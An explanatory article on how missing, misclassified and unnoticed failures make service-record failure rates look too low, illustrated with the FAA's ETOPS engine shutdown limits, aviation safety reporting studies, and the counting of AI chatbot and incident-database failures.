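# Missing failures in service records: how underreporting and poor detection distort failure rates in aviation and AI

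## How service records become a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of times a product fails divided by the amount of use it gets. Engineers can estimate it from laboratory tests or calculations before the product goes on sale. Once customers are using the product, engineers can estimate the rate more directly from its service record, by dividing the number of reported failures by the hours, miles or other units of use over the same period. An accurate count is hard to get because it leaves out any failure that nobody notices, that nobody reports, or that someone files under another heading. These missing failures make the product look more reliable than it is.

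Airliner engines are a good case for studying the problem because a regulator made their failure rate a condition for permission to fly certain routes. Since 1985, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, has let airlines fly twin-engine airliners on long routes over oceans and empty land, based partly on how rarely their engines stop in flight.

### Why twin-engine airliners stayed near airports

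A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but it then has no spare and must land soon, so the distance to the nearest usable runway affects safety. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), a guidance circular for airlines, gives the history of limits on that distance. In 1936, an applicant flying an airplane with two piston engines had to show that the route had usable airfields at least every 100 miles. From 1953, two- and three-engine airplanes had to stay within 60 minutes' flying time of an adequate airport (now calculated at the airplane's speed in still air with one engine out). In 1964, regulators freed three-engine airplanes from the limit but kept it for twins, whose engines they did not consider reliable enough. The limit applied over land as well as water.

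By the early 1980s jet engines failed much less often than the piston engines of the 1950s. The FAA noted in *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985) that the new twins could also match the payload and range of many older airliners with three or four engines. Airlines wanted to fly them across the Atlantic. In 1977 the agency had already allowed flights in the Caribbean up to 75 minutes from an airport, according to FAA (2007). The 1985 circular raised the maximum to 120 minutes for airplanes and airlines that qualified, and a 1988 revision raised it to 180. The final rule of 2007 made the program part of federal regulation and made it possible to approve flights beyond 180 minutes. The program is called ETOPS and originally covered only twins. The name now stands for "extended operations" because the 2007 rule also applies to some very long passenger flights by airplanes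 with more engines.

For ETOPS, the FAA approves the type design, meaning a particular airplane model with a particular engine model, and separately approves each airline's maintenance, dispatch and training. Type design approval has requirements such as three independent sources of electrical power and cargo fire suppression that lasts as long as the longest diversion, but it depends heavily on the engines' record in service.

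At first, that record did not have to meet a fixed shutdown rate. Under the 1985 circular, FAA specialists reviewed a candidate airplane's significant engine failures, looked for a correction for each, and judged whether the chance of losing both engines for unrelated reasons was 1 in 100 million per hour or less. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003), the proposal that preceded the final rule, describes this as a "fix all problems" approach. The agency kept requiring modifications as new problems turned up, and several airlines objected. The 1988 revision added a maximum shutdown rate, which the FAA could use to gauge the approved fleet.

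If engines fail independently, the chance of losing both is roughly proportional to the square of the single-engine shutdown rate, so halving that rate cuts the chance to about a quarter. The FAA's 2003 proposal uses this relationship in an index that multiplies route length, average distance to a diversion airport and the square of the shutdown rate. For a route of 5,500 nautical miles, an average diversion distance of 800 nautical miles and a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, the index is 5,500 × 800 × 0.02² = 1,760. The index is useful only for comparison. At a rate of 0.01, the product of the two distances could be four times as large for the same index.

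Squaring the shutdown rate to estimate the chance of losing both engines is valid only if the engines fail independently. The FAA considered the bigger threat on long flights to be shared causes, such as empty fuel tanks, volcanic ash, or one mechanic making the same mistake on both engines. A low shutdown rate gives much less assurance against those.

### Events over exposure

A failure rate is the number of events divided by exposure, the amount of use over which the failures were counted. For ETOPS, the event is an in-flight shutdown (IFSD), which occurs when an engine stops or the crew shuts it down in flight for any cause, excluding planned shutdowns for training. Exposure is measured in engine-hours, so a twin-engine aircraft that runs both engines for ten hours adds twenty. The FAA uses a 12-month rolling average, so each month the newest month's shutdowns and hours replace those from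 the same month a year earlier.

Two choices about exposure affect the result. The calculation covers the world fleet, meaning every airplane with that airplane-engine combination at every airline, on short domestic flights as well as ocean crossings. It also uses engine-hours rather than flight-hours. Boeing asked the FAA to switch to flight-hours, but the agency declined because the industry had tracked engine-hours since the start of the program. Engines also run on the ground, so the published rate should be slightly lower than a rate per flight-hour.

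The thresholds come from the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, an appendix to the US airworthiness standards. The last two columns below are calculated from its figures, and the final column assumes a fleet that logged 250,000 engine-hours in the 12 months.

| Diversion time | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 world-fleet engine-hours | Engine-hours per shutdown | Most shutdowns allowed in 250,000 engine-hours |
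| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 20,000 | 12 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | 100,000 | 2 |

A manufacturer whose fleet has a rate between 0.02 and 0.05 must list corrective actions that would bring it down to 0.02. The FAA can also approve a combination slightly above any of the limits, for instance when a small fleet has had one unlucky shutdown.

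The limit stays at 0.01 for all diversions longer than 180 minutes. The FAA reasoned that, at this rate, both engines are so unlikely to fail independently that other systems, such as fire suppression, should determine the maximum diversion time. European regulators preferred a limit that falls gradually from 0.014 for a three-hour diversion to 0.01 for a ten-hour one.

The world fleet must normally accumulate at least 250,000 engine-hours before the manufacturer can rely on service experience. That is roughly what 34 twin-engine airplanes log in a year if each flies ten hours a day. The FAA reasoned in 1985 that an assessment needed about that much use to show trends and significant problems. A copy of the rule on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US regulations, still had the number on 2 September 2026. The FAA may accept fewer hours if the manufacturer has other relevant evidence,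 such as experience with the same engine on another airplane. Manufacturers can instead use Early ETOPS, which replaces most or all of the service record with extra design analysis and testing. The FAA introduced it with the Boeing 777.

The last column of the table shows why missing reports matter so much here. With 250,000 engine-hours, five shutdowns meet the 180-minute limit and six do not, so one missing report can make a fleet that exceeds the limit appear to meet it. Larger fleets can have more shutdowns before exceeding a limit. In the FAA's example, 100 twins flying ten hours a day log 730,000 engine-hours a year and can have seven shutdowns while staying under 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours. Ten such airplanes log 73,000 engine-hours, and a single shutdown raises their rate for the year to 0.014.

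### From the cockpit to the regulator's table

Suppose an engine on a twin-engine airliner loses oil pressure over the Atlantic. The crew sees the warning, shuts the engine down, flies to the nearest suitable airport and records the event. Mechanics inspect the engine. The airline's engineers then decide what kind of event it was and what caused it, because US operating rules require airlines in the ETOPS program to investigate every in-flight shutdown and tell the FAA what they are doing to prevent another.

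The event also has to reach the manufacturers, because they report on the world fleet. *ETOPS reporting requirements* (2024), from the aircraft repair trade association ARSA, reproduces the regulation. The airplane maker and the engine maker, as holders of the type certificates (the design approvals), must each report every month to their FAA certification office on each approved airplane-engine combination. The FAA may let them report quarterly once the rate has stayed low enough for long enough. When a manufacturer applies for approval on the basis of service experience, it must list each shutdown with the engine's serial number and position, the phase of flight, the weather, the circumstances leading up to the shutdown and its cause. The failure over the Atlantic adds one to the numerator only at the end of this chain.

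The event can drop out at three points along the way.

Somebody has to notice a failure before it can be counted. Crews probably miss very few engines that stop in cruise. Failures of backup equipment are easier to miss, because a standby pump can be broken for weeks before anyone needs it.

A failure counts toward the right rate only if someone classifies it correctly. A pilot may clear a compressor stall, a breakdown of the airflow inside the engine, by briefly switching the engine's start control off and on, after which the engine runs normally for the rest of the flight. Some in the industry argued that such an event should not count as a shutdown. The FAA disagreed, and the regulatory definition, as quoted in PilotsCafe's *In-flight shutdown (IFSD)*, includes cycling the start control "however briefly". An airline that files the event as a stall leaves one shutdown out of the rate, though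 its mechanics know what happened.

An airline can recognise a shutdown and label it properly but still fail to report it, or report it to the engine maker and not to the airplane maker. For airlines outside the United States, the FAA depends heavily on the data that reaches the manufacturers. It was aware of the risk of missing reports from the start, and the 1985 circular asked for data from the operator, the engine maker and the airplane maker "to ensure completeness".

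### Completeness

Completeness, written c, is the share of real failures that end up in the record. It is the product of three shares:

c = d × a × r

Here d is the share of real failures that people notice, a is the share of noticed failures that they classify correctly, and r is the share of correctly classified failures that they report. If each share is 0.9, then of 1,000 real failures people notice 900, classify 810 correctly and report 729. Completeness is 0.729, so the records miss about 27% of real failures even though each step loses only 10%.

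Each share has to be measured on the failures that got through the previous step. If all three are measured on all failures instead, their product is correct only when the losses at each step are independent. Often they are related, because minor failures, for example, are easy to overlook and also easy to leave unreported.

The recorded failure rate equals the true rate multiplied by c, the fraction of failures that are recorded. Since c cannot exceed 1, missing failures can only lower the recorded rate and make reliability look higher than it is. If c is 0.729, a fleet with a recorded rate of 0.020 per 1,000 engine-hours, just inside the 180-minute limit, has a true rate of about 0.027. Because the risk of losing both engines depends on the square of the rate, the FAA's index for that fleet should be almost twice the value calculated from the recorded rate.

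Other mistakes can push the rate up. If the shutdown reports are complete but some airlines' engine-hours are missing, the denominator is too small. Five shutdowns over 250,000 hours give a rate of 0.020 per 1,000 hours, but the same five over a recorded 200,000 give 0.025. Duplicate reports also raise the rate, by making the numerator too large. The airplane maker and the engine maker both report on the same airplanes, so an analyst who merges their lists carelessly can count one shutdown twice. Overstated hours lower the rate and add to the effect of missing shutdowns. An airline that reports neither its shutdowns nor its hours distorts the rate least, because it is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. The rate stays about right as long as that airline's engines are typical.

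The same problem arises when people trust AI systems because of their service records. A company may argue that its driving software or customer-service chatbot is safe because it has failed only so many times in so many miles or conversations. Computers can log the miles and conversations automatically, so the exposure figure is likely to be nearly complete. But a failure enters the record only if someone recognises it, decides that the AI system was at fault, and reports it. Pilots will almost always notice a dead engine, but a customer who believes a chatbot's wrong answer won't report it, and the company will count the conversation as a success. If users and reviewers notice one failure in five, the published failure rate will be a fifth of the true one, even if the company classifies and records every noticed failure correctly.

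## Deciding which events count and what caused them

An analyst with a complete set of engine reports can still calculate several different failure rates. She can count only the engines that stopped or also include those that kept running without useful thrust, and she can count every stoppage or only those she attributes to the engine's design. Analysts have to decide what counts as a failure before they can work out how complete the record is.

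### Shutdowns and other losses of thrust

In its 1985 circular, the FAA asked applicants to list every engine shutdown, on the ground and in flight, for all causes except normal training. The list had to include flameouts, in which the flame inside the engine goes out. The agency wanted similar details about every occasion when an engine's thrust was below the intended level, for any reason. It also asked how often mechanics had removed engines unexpectedly, and how many delays, cancellations and diversions were due to the engines. Its specialists needed all this because, in the FAA's view, no single measure could establish reliability.

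The shutdown rate covers a narrower set of events. Shutdowns from any cause count, but the current US definition, which PilotsCafe reproduces, excludes an engine that stops and immediately relights automatically, and one that keeps running but fails to give the desired thrust.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, makes the same two exclusions in AMC 20-6, its ETOPS guidance, but requires reports of both kinds of event. The FAA counts shutdowns while the airplane is airborne, whereas EASA counts them from the take-off decision speed, beyond which the crew should continue the take-off, until touchdown. An engine that shuts down on the runway just after decision speed therefore counts in Europe but not in the United States. This difference covers only seconds of a flight, but the engines are running near full power during them.

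The exclusion for low thrust is more important, because pilots often have a choice. If one engine starts to vibrate badly during an ocean crossing, the crew can shut it down or leave it running at idle. At idle it still drives a generator and a hydraulic pump, and the crew may be able to use it again for the landing, so idling can be the better decision. But an idling engine gives almost no thrust, so the airplane has to descend to an altitude it can hold on the other engine and may have to divert, much as it would after a shutdown. The world fleet's shutdown count includes the event only if the crew shuts the engine down.

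A fleet's shutdown rate therefore depends partly on how pilots handle failing engines. If airlines train crews to prefer idling them, the rate falls without any engine becoming more reliable. There is still a good argument for the exclusion, because investigators can easily establish whether an engine stopped, while "less thrust than intended" covers everything from a slight shortfall to a practically useless engine. A rate that included every shortfall would be hard to interpret. Regulators have mostly kept the rate narrow and collected the other events separately.

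That works only if the other list includes the events that the rate leaves out. In the appendix to the 1985 circular, the FAA asked about cases where "achieved thrust was below the intended level". A pilot who deliberately selects idle gets the thrust he intended, so an airline reading the words literally could leave the event out. Elsewhere, the circular mentioned engines that the pilot had throttled back, but only as part of the "available data" on significant losses of thrust. EASA removed the ambiguity by asking for every case in which the crew acted to reduce thrust below the normal level. For engines that it approves without a service record, it also expects manufacturers to track precautionary thrust reductions, except those made during troubleshooting that the flight manual allows.

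US airlines worked from a different list of events. Under the 2007 text of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS*, an airline had 72 hours to tell its local FAA office about an engine shutdown, a thrust change the crew had not commanded, or a case where the crew could not control an engine or get the thrust they wanted. The airline also had to investigate the cause of each event. A precautionary reduction to idle does not clearly belong on this list, because the crew commanded it. The airline would clearly have to report it if the flight diverted or if the fault was a failure in a system that matters to ETOPS safety. Even then, the event would not count toward the airline's shutdown rate.

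### Design causes and all causes

The circular limited the probability of losing both engines to one in 100 million per hour (10⁻⁸), counting independent failures from any cause. For independent failures with design-related causes, the FAA wanted a probability of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less. "Design related" meant attributable to hardware or software, so a shutdown that followed a mechanic's or pilot's mistake counted only in the all-cause calculation.

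Shutdowns caused by an engine's design are separated from those caused by maintenance because a manufacturer can redesign a weak turbine blade but can't make an airline check the oil. One airline's poor maintenance is also weak evidence of how the same engine will perform elsewhere. The FAA approved the type design and each airline's program separately, so it had to know whether a shutdown reflected on the design or the program.

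Attributing an event to a cause often takes judgement. Suppose a mechanic installs an oil seal backward and the engine loses its oil on the next flight. The manufacturer can reasonably call this a maintenance error. The airline can reply that a seal that fits both ways was bound to go in backward sooner or later, and that a small redesign would prevent it. Both accounts are true, but the event stays in the count of design failures only under the airline's. The all-cause count includes it either way.

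The people closest to the evidence also have a stake in what the cause of a shutdown is found to be. The airline investigates its own shutdowns, including those its own mechanics may have caused. Under the regulation excerpted by ARSA (2024), the holder of the type certificate must investigate shutdowns attributable to the design of its product. Someone has to attribute a shutdown to the design before this duty applies, and the manufacturer will usually have a view on whether the design was responsible.

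Some companies report an "in-flight shutdown rate" that excludes shutdowns with causes outside the engine. Honeywell's *TFE / ATF / TPE Reliability Reporting Definitions*, an undated set of rules for some of its turbofan and turboprop engines, includes only "chargeable" shutdowns in the rate. These are shutdowns associated with a primary failure, meaning a component failure that produces symptoms and is the main reason for unscheduled maintenance. Failures that result from maintenance errors, operating errors or foreign object damage, which includes bird strikes, lightning and weather, are not primary failures. A shutdown caused by a bird strike would therefore count toward an ETOPS rate but not toward this one.

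Honeywell counts some doubtful cases. If an engine flames out and engineers can't tell whether the electronic control or the rest of the fuel control system was at fault, the shutdown is still chargeable. This is a sensible default because a company that left out unexplained events could lower its rate by investigating less.

An invented fleet shows how much these rules can matter, even when every airline reports every event. Over 250,000 engine-hours, the fleet has six shutdowns from hardware faults, two after maintenance errors and one because a pilot shuts down an engine by mistake. In a tenth event, the crew leaves a vibrating engine at idle for the rest of the flight.

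| What the analyst counts | Events | Rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing both engines, per flight-hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdowns from design causes | 6 | 0.024 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Shutdowns from all causes | 9 | 0.036 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| All-cause shutdowns and the engine at idle | 10 | 0.040 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

All three rates fall between the US limits for 180-minute and 120-minute diversions, so the choice of rule would not change which limits this fleet meets. It would matter for a fleet with five hardware shutdowns, which just meets the 180-minute limit if only those count. Counting two more shutdowns that followed maintenance errors would raise its rate to 0.028, above that limit.

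The last column comes from a formula that EASA uses for twins:

p = [2 × C × (T − t) × M × t] / T

Here p is the chance per flight-hour of losing both engines to independent failures, T is the planned length of the flight in hours, and t is the time needed to reach a runway after the first failure. C is the shutdown rate in cruise, and M is the rate for the remaining engine, which works harder during the diversion. The formula includes the 2 because either engine can fail first. Based on ten years of manufacturers' data on large engines, EASA sets C at half the overall shutdown rate and M at twice that rate. For a ten-hour flight with a three-hour diversion, the formula reduces to 4.2 times the square of the overall rate per engine-hour.

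The figures in the table are only illustrative, because EASA gives this formula for diversions longer than three hours and uses an older expression for shorter ones. They still show what happens when someone compares a rate with the wrong target. For diversions of up to 180 minutes, the European limit on losing all thrust from independent causes is 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The regulator set it by allowing this one cause 1% of a fatal accident rate of 0.3 per million flying hours. The invented fleet meets the limit on its design-only rate but fails on its all-cause rate, which is the one the limit applies to.

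The two American targets of 1985 give the opposite result. The fleet's all-cause figure of 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ is inside the limit of 10⁻⁸, but its design figure of 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ is more than twice the limit of 10⁻⁹. Suppose investigators look again at three of the six hardware shutdowns and decide that poor maintenance caused them. The design rate halves to 0.012 and the chance of losing both engines from design causes falls to 0.6 × 10⁻⁹, which meets the target, although the number of engines that stopped in flight is still nine. FAA specialists also used engineering judgement and would not have approved a fleet on this arithmetic alone, but the example shows why a design-only rate should be reported with an all-cause rate.

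Another reason to include human errors is that counting only design failures leaves out some of the events that most resemble accidents. According to EASA, accidents involving engines have mostly come from uncontained failures (in which parts of the engine burst through its casing), shared causes, and human error, including crews mishandling an engine failure.

Manufacturers now report the world-fleet rate for all causes, so attributing a shutdown to a mechanic's error no longer lowers it. The assigned cause can still affect an approval, because EASA requires the applicant to show that the fleet will meet its target rate after corrective actions and lets engineers estimate how much each action will improve reliability. If they misjudge the cause of a shutdown, the fix will not work and the predicted rate will be too low. EASA also warns against judging a fleet by its rate alone, since a single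 serious event may call for action even when the fleet meets its target.

### Whose failure is a wrong answer?

Suppose an airline's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she can get a refund. This could be a model failure, if the language model invented the refund rule, or a fault in the surrounding software, if that software fetched last year's policy and the model summarised it accurately. It could also be a user error, if the customer gave the wrong ticket number, or misuse, if she persuaded the chatbot to promise money that she knew she was not owed. The airline's transcript may end with the same sentence in all four cases.

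The airline normally makes the first decision, since it runs the chatbot and keeps the logs. If it bought the model from another company, that company might accept only the invented rule as its own failure. The airline should accept the outdated policy as well, because it put the product together. The FAA drew a similar boundary in the 1985 circular, which defined an engine as the basic assembly with the essential accessories that its maker supplies, and a propulsion system as everything necessary for propulsion. A fault in the airplane's fuel supply can stop an engine that has nothing wrong with it, and the shutdown counts because the approval covers the airplane and engine together. Anyone who publishes a chatbot's failure rate should likewise make clear whether it covers the model or the whole product.

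User error raises the same problem as the backward oil seal. If many customers give the wrong ticket number, the airline could have the chatbot confirm the ticket before answering. A company that classifies all such cases as user error will report a lower failure rate and have less reason to improve the product.

Whether misuse belongs in the count depends on what the company claims. If it claims the chatbot gives honest customers correct answers, the company can leave out failures from conversations where users tried to trick the chatbot, as long as it also removes those conversations from the exposure figure. If it claims the chatbot resists manipulation, each successful trick is a failure, and attributing these failures to the user would leave almost nothing to count.

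An all-cause count avoids many of these arguments and is usually more useful to a customer deciding whether to rely on a product. But it depends heavily on who the users are. A model that performs well for trained staff may have a much higher all-cause rate when the public starts using it, so a developer comparing two versions would have to allow for differences in their users. The ETOPS solution was to count every event and record its cause, so that engineers could still work out the narrower rate. AI companies could do the same.

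### What incident editors found hard to classify

The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, have for years had to decide which events count as incidents and what caused them. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 of its incidents and described the difficulties that had come up. The database defines an incident broadly, as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Near harm includes events such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights without hitting anyone.

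Several official definitions from 2024 are narrower. Paeth and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act's definition of "serious incident" and the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) both depend on harm. The OECD uses a separate term, hazard, for events that could lead to harm. A wrong medical answer that the patient ignores is thus much like a malfunctioning engine at idle, because whether either one counts depends on what a person did next.

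Editors also struggled to decide how many incidents they had. A machine translation system can make the same offensive mistake for thousands of people, and a popular chatbot that rarely invents answers can still mislead thousands of users. The database's staff proposed the term "variant" for an event with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as a known incident. Grouping events this way helps people learn what can go wrong, but the numerator of a failure rate has to include every occurrence, just as ten shutdowns from one bad bearing design count as ten.

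Other harms cannot be divided into separate events, so a rate of events per million uses cannot describe them, however good the reporting is. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues found it unclear when the faulty components came into use, when the harm ended, and whether to record one incident or one for each family. YouTube was accused of disproportionately recommending election fraud content to the people most sceptical of the result. Any harm there was spread across society, and no single recommendation was obviously a failure.

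Causes were even harder to determine, partly because editors work from press reports, legal allegations and other public documents, which often omit technical details. Better access would not settle every case, because saying that an AI system caused a harm means that the harm would not have happened without the system's behavior, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Developers and deployers know more, but Paeth and colleagues note that their customers may have customized the system and that the logs may be inadequate, corrupted or gone. Paeth and colleagues expect some information to be missing even where the law requires companies to report.

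Two groups have added their own labels to part of the collection. One scheme, Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers the technical causes of 188 incidents. Its annotators mark each cause as known or merely potential, and record their reasoning and the passage they relied on. An analyst can report one total for known causes and another that includes potential causes, which is more honest than putting every case in one category. The scheme does not suit incidents in which nothing technical failed, such as those involving a deepfake generator that worked as its maker intended. A count restricted to technical failures leaves these out, so it resembles the design-only shutdown rate.

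The other scheme, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, classifies the harm in 214 incidents. Its developers repeatedly revised the definitions, examples and instructions to get annotators to agree. Paeth and colleagues report that this reduced the variation between annotators, but some remained, partly because people have different cultural and personal experiences. They found it especially difficult to establish whether intangible harm had occurred. They do not report how often annotators agreed.

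A company can measure this for its own reviewers and work out how much it matters. Suppose two reviewers each label the same 200 wrong answers, drawn from a million conversations, as model failures or something else. The first finds 120 model failures and the second finds 100, and they agree on 90 of these. They also agree that 70 answers were not model failures, so they agree on 160 of the 200, or 80%. That sounds better than it is, because two people labelling at random with the same overall frequencies would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

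κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this case the failure rate is 90 per million conversations if both reviewers must blame the model and 130 if one is enough. The company should publish that range, or at least say which rule it used.

High agreement among reviewers does not prove that their labels are right. If a company's guide requires them to treat every badly worded question as a user error, they may agree almost perfectly and still leave out failures that most customers would count.

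## Noticing failures in aircraft and in deployed AI systems

Pilots almost always notice when an engine stops in flight. But during the diversion that follows, a twin-engine airplane relies on equipment such as standby pumps and backup generators. This equipment does little or nothing on a normal flight, so it can fail without the crew noticing.

### Latent failures

A failure is latent if it gives no sign until something else fails or someone inspects the part. For example, a standby hydraulic pump may run only when the main pump stops. While the main pump is working, the pressure stays normal even if the standby pump has failed.

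How often an airplane flies with a dead standby pump depends on both how often pumps fail and how long the failures stay hidden. Suppose a part fails at random at a rate of λ per hour, and mechanics test it every T hours and replace it if it is dead. The chance that it is dead at a given moment averages about λT/2 when λT is small. A pump that fails once in 10,000 hours is therefore dead about 0.05% of the time if mechanics test it every ten hours, and about 5% of the time if they test it every 1,000 hours. At the longer interval, about ten airplanes in a fleet of 200 are flying with a dead standby pump at any moment, and the airline has no record of these failures.

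An appendix to the FAA's 1985 circular contains a rule for failures that are hard to detect. A designer must assume that any single part can fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and show that the airplane can still land safely. The designer must also consider further failures on the same flight, unless the combination is extremely improbable. If a critical failure "cannot readily be detected", the designer must count it as already present, in addition to the first failure.

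A designer who cannot show that anyone would notice a failed standby pump has to assume that it has failed and ask what happens when the main pump fails too. If the airplane could not land safely with both pumps failed, she has to change the design. She could add a third pump, fit a sensor that lights a warning in the cockpit, or make the standby pump easy to test before each flight. The FAA's list of fail-safe principles includes failure indication and the ability to test a part. In the same circular, the FAA asked applicants to show that the cooling system for essential electronics would give an adequate indication that it was working, before departure and in flight.

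The rule is far too pessimistic as an estimate, since it treats a pump that is broken 5% of the time as always broken. But the FAA meant it as a test of the design, and a designer who assumes too many failures ends up with a safer airplane. An analyst who divides recorded failures by hours makes the opposite assumption, that no failure went unnoticed.

### How airlines look for hidden trouble

Airlines that fly twin-engine airplanes on ETOPS routes have to look for failures before they become apparent. The FAA's 2008 circular requires a check before each ETOPS flight, normally no more than two to four hours before departure. Mechanics review the maintenance records, inspect the airplane inside and out, and check how much oil the engines contain and how fast they use it. The check can itself cause problems. The FAA warned that engines had shut down and flights had diverted after some airlines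 serviced fluids improperly or failed to deal with high oil consumption.

A single inspection may not reveal that an engine is using too much oil. Suppose a mechanic adds four quarts before an ocean crossing. If the engine was last filled 40 flying hours ago, it is using 0.1 quart an hour, but if it was filled ten hours ago, it is using 0.4, which may be a leak. The oil level looks the same either way, so the mechanic can tell the difference only if someone recorded the earlier quantities. The FAA therefore wants continuous monitoring that includes flights outside the ETOPS program, and suggests that airlines can record the oil quantity shown in the cockpit at each stop.

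Airlines also have to monitor the condition of their engines, using measurements such as rotor speeds and exhaust gas temperature. A worn engine tends to run hotter for the same thrust, so engineers can spot the wear as a trend over many flights, well before a pilot would notice it. The FAA recommends analysing the data at least every five days. For conditions that nobody can otherwise inspect, the 1985 circular called for inspections at fixed intervals.

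Backup equipment needs a different approach because it produces little data while it is off. The auxiliary power unit (APU), for example, is a small turbine that can drive a generator if an engine's generator is lost. An APU that starts at the gate may not start after hours in the cold at cruising altitude. For airplanes that must have an APU but don't normally run it on the ETOPS part of a flight, the FAA requires airlines to test it in the air, after two hours of cold soak. Airlines have to sample every airplane in turn. If they kept testing the same few, they would miss a failed APU on another airplane.

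The FAA tells an airline to look for common causes if its APU start success rate over 12 months drops below 95%. This check is weak when there are few tests. Suppose an airline makes 40 test starts in a year and its APUs really start only 90% of the time. It still has about a 22% chance of seeing two failures or fewer, which would keep its rate at or above 95%. The airline may also retry after a failed first attempt, within the manufacturer's limits, so it has to be clear whether its rate counts attempts or eventual starts.

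Mechanics find other failures when they take an engine off the airplane. Under the 1985 circular, the FAA's specialists could treat an unscheduled removal as a significant failure even if no engine had stopped in flight. These removals matter because good monitoring keeps events out of the shutdown count. If mechanics find metal from a failing bearing in the oil and change the engine that night, the shutdown rate correctly leaves out the failure because the flight was normal. But the removal may be the only evidence of a weak bearing, and at an airline with less careful monitoring the same bearing could stop an engine over the ocean.

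Some failures have no instrument to detect them. Most airliners take cabin air from the engines, and leaking oil can contaminate it. According to *Health consequences of exposure to aircraft contaminated air and fume events*, a medical review, aircraft carry no detectors for contaminated air, so nobody can give an accurate rate for these events. Crews rely on smell, and may notice nothing if the contamination builds up gradually. Most reported events are obvious ones, such as a sudden mechanical failure that fills the cabin with fumes.

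### Recorded flight data compared with crew reports

Airlines can check what their crews notice against data the airplane records. Onboard recorders log speed, altitude, control inputs and other values throughout a flight, and software later searches the log for values outside set limits. Pilots file safety reports separately, so an airline can find out how many of the recorded events its crews also reported.

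In *Accidents*, Nichanian, Li and Braithwaite of Cranfield University compared the events flagged by software with crew reports at a major European airline from June 2019 to May 2021. The software flagged 3,702 events in 123,140 flights, or about 30 per 1,000 flights. Crews had reported only 398 of them, or about 3 per 1,000 flights. The events were deviations in how the airplane flew, such as a hard terrain warning or too much speed, and the airline grouped them by the kind of accident they could lead to.

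| Possible accident | Recorded events | Events with a crew report | Share reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running off the runway | 2,327 | 101 | 4.3% |
| Loss of control in flight | 895 | 149 | 16.6% |
| Flying into terrain under control | 307 | 55 | 17.9% |
| Mid-air collision | 173 | 93 | 53.8% |
| All | 3,702 | 398 | 10.8% |

Crews filed 101 reports of warning signs of a runway accident and 93 of warning signs of a collision, so an analyst who had only those reports would think the two were about equally common. But the recorded data contained more than 13 times as many runway events. The runway events also had the highest average severity score, which the airline calculates with an algorithm.

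Alarms and reporting rules probably explain much of the gap. When another airplane comes too close, the collision avoidance system orders the pilots to climb or descend, and they must report the order. Reporting was optional for the other collision events, which were altitude deviations. In the first of the study's three periods, orders to climb or descend made up 49% of the 128 collision events, or about 63, and crews reported 71 events in total. If they reported every order, they reported about 8 of the 65 altitude deviations, or 12%, which is close to the share reported for loss of control in the same period.

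Crews also left most of the serious events unreported. About one in five events in the highest severity band had a report. The reporting rate was lowest, at 5.6%, in the second-lowest band rather than the lowest. Nichanian and colleagues attribute this to collision events, which crews often report even though their severity scores are fairly low.

These figures don't separate failures to notice from failures to report, so the 10.8% is best read as reflecting both. A pilot may not report an approach that was too fast because they didn't realise it was, thought it harmless or worried about blame. Nichanian and colleagues suggest that pilots recognise outside threats, such as nearby traffic, more easily than problems with their own flying, such as descending too fast. They also cite earlier research in which pilots were less likely to report their own errors than problems with weather, procedures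 or equipment.

Long-haul crews reported 15.9% of their events (107 of 674) and short-haul crews 9.6% (291 of 3,028). A standard comparison puts the gap at more than four standard errors, although Nichanian and colleagues treat it as not statistically significant. Events on the same crew's flights may not be independent, which would weaken the result somewhat, but chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Completeness of reporting can apparently differ between two parts of one airline, so applying a single average to both could be misleading.

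Recorded data are incomplete too. The software finds only the deviations for which someone has set a limit, so it will miss a crew's misreading of a clearance if the flight stays within every limit. An airline therefore needs both flight data and crew reports. IATA's *Performance Assessment of Pilot*, guidance from the airlines' trade association on how pilots respond to collision alerts, includes separate questions on whether the crew filed a report and whether anyone reviewed the flight data.

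### AI errors that users accept as correct

Some AI failures are as obvious as a stopped engine. A chatbot may show an error message or break off mid-sentence, and a driverless car may hit a parked van. A fluent wrong answer is harder to notice, like a failed standby pump. Users often ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they cannot easily tell that the chatbot's answer is wrong. They will find out only if they check it, or if they rely on it and something goes wrong.

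Lawyers, for example, have filed briefs that cite court decisions a chatbot invented. An invented decision can have a believable name, court and date, and even a quotation, so a reader has little reason to suspect it. People notice these fabrications mainly by looking up the citations. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to do so, and judges have staff who can. Legal databases make it fairly easy to establish that a case doesn't exist.

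Most chatbot answers get much less scrutiny. If a lawyer uses the same chatbot to write private advice for a client, no opponent will read it. Even in court, a chatbot's wrong summary of a real decision is harder to catch than an invented decision, because the case turns up in a search and someone has to read it to find the error. The number of fabricated citations that courts expose therefore depends on how much people check as well as on how often chatbots invent cases. If judges began to check every citation, the number could rise even while the chatbots improved.

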